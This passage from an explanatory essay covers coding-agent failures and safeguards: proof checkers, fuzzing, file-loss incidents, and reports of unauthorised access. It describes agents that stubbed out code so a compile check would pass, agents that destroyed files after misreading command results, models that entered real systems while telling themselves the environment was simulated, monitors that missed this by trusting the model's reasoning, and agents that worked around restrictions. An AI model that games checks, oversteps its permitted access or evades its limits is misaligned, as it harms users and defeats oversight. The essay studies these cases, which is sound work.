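Sumner's weaker check, that the code compile, caused trouble before the stronger one replaced it. Some agents passed it by replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs. They had read the error messages correctly but failed at revision, changing the code to make it compile rather than do its job. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

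The million assertions did not catch every error, and the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust line looked the same, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the file was added only in the debugging version. The agents did not notice the problem because no test result pointed to it. Sumner's team has since added round-the-clock fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to around 15 proposed fixes.

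The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison found evidence in his copy of Claude Code that the tool already runs on the Rust version. Few other jobs come with both a working program to copy and a test suite this thorough.

### Working against a proof checker

A proof checker is stricter than any test suite, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this strictness suits language models unusually well. An invented step does no harm, since the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again.

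In the review formula, such a checker has a detection rate of 1 for invalid proofs and a false alarm rate of 0 for valid ones, so progress depends only on how often the agent can repair a rejected attempt. The checker prevents the agent from mistaking an invalid proof for a finished one, although the agent can still get stuck on a bad approach.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the task was to express a proof in a form a computer could check. Without a checker, an agent that got each intermediate theorem right 99.9% of the time would have had less than a one in a trillion chance of getting them all right.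 The checker catches an error in an early theorem before the rest of the proof can rely on it.

The same method can guarantee properties of software that tests check only on a sample of inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. If a bug makes a property false, no valid proof exists, so the agent has to repair the code before it can finish.

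EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 specific test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They establish that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but not that the library returns correct answers.

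Errors can also occur in the software that verified code depends on. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the library needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime, so the checker could not catch the error.

### Lost files

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its next commands destroyed all but the last file. According to Gupta's analysis in the same database, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist on Windows can rename the file instead. The first file took the name intended for the folder, and each later file replaced the one before it under that name.

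The agent misinterpreted the result of the first command. The move commands then made matters worse because each did something valid that the agent didn't intend. Listing the destination before the first move would have shown, with almost no effort, that it didn't exist.

When Gupta asked for the files back, the agent searched for a folder that had never existed. Slashdot quotes the agent's eventual admission: "My review of the commands confirms my gross incompetence." The review correctly identified the failed command, but by then the files were gone. Unlike Gupta's desktop, the environment in Reflexion resets between attempts, so a diagnosis made after a failure is still useful there.

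In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe, a user of Google's developer forum, describes a similar loss. An agent running Claude tried to delete one conflicting folder and instead wiped the whole directory of a web application. The agent reported that the delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Deleting one folder rarely takes that long, so the delay was a warning. The agent most likely failed at observation, first by not confirming what the command would delete and then by not checking what it was doing.

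We should be careful with both diagnoses. They rely partly on explanations the agents wrote after the event, which may be no more than plausible stories. Neither account gives the number of folders the same agents moved or deleted without trouble.

### Discounted evidence and ignored restrictions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, the company had attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

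The models saw evidence in their context that their environment was real, but interpreted it in a way that let them continue. To test this, Anthropic showed individual tool results from the most serious incident to fresh copies of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model's interpretation of a tool result depended on the reasoning that came before it.

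Anthropic also restarted the model from points within the trajectory after editing the evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This method partly makes up for the usual weakness of incident records, because an investigator can keep the model and the history the same, change one piece of evidence, and measure how much that affects the next action.

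Reruns also show how much the outcome of a single trajectory can depend on luck. In another incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. The original trajectory alone would suggest that feedback worked, if slowly.

The other two cases involved different failures. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It almost never questioned that assumption, yet it proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the action. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead after being unable to abort its task. This was a failure to stop, caused partly by the harness, much as in ImpossibleBench before agents could ask for help.

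Reviewing the agent's reasoning was not a dependable safeguard either, because a reviewer that reads the agent's justification can pick up the same mistake. When Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Bun's reviewers, by contrast, saw the code but not the argument for it.

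These incidents were rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. They also happened in tests where the model had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

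Milder failures to stop have occurred in more ordinary work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the agent met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Developers often want an agent to persist when a tool breaks, but these agents treated limits on what they were allowed to do as technical faults too. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
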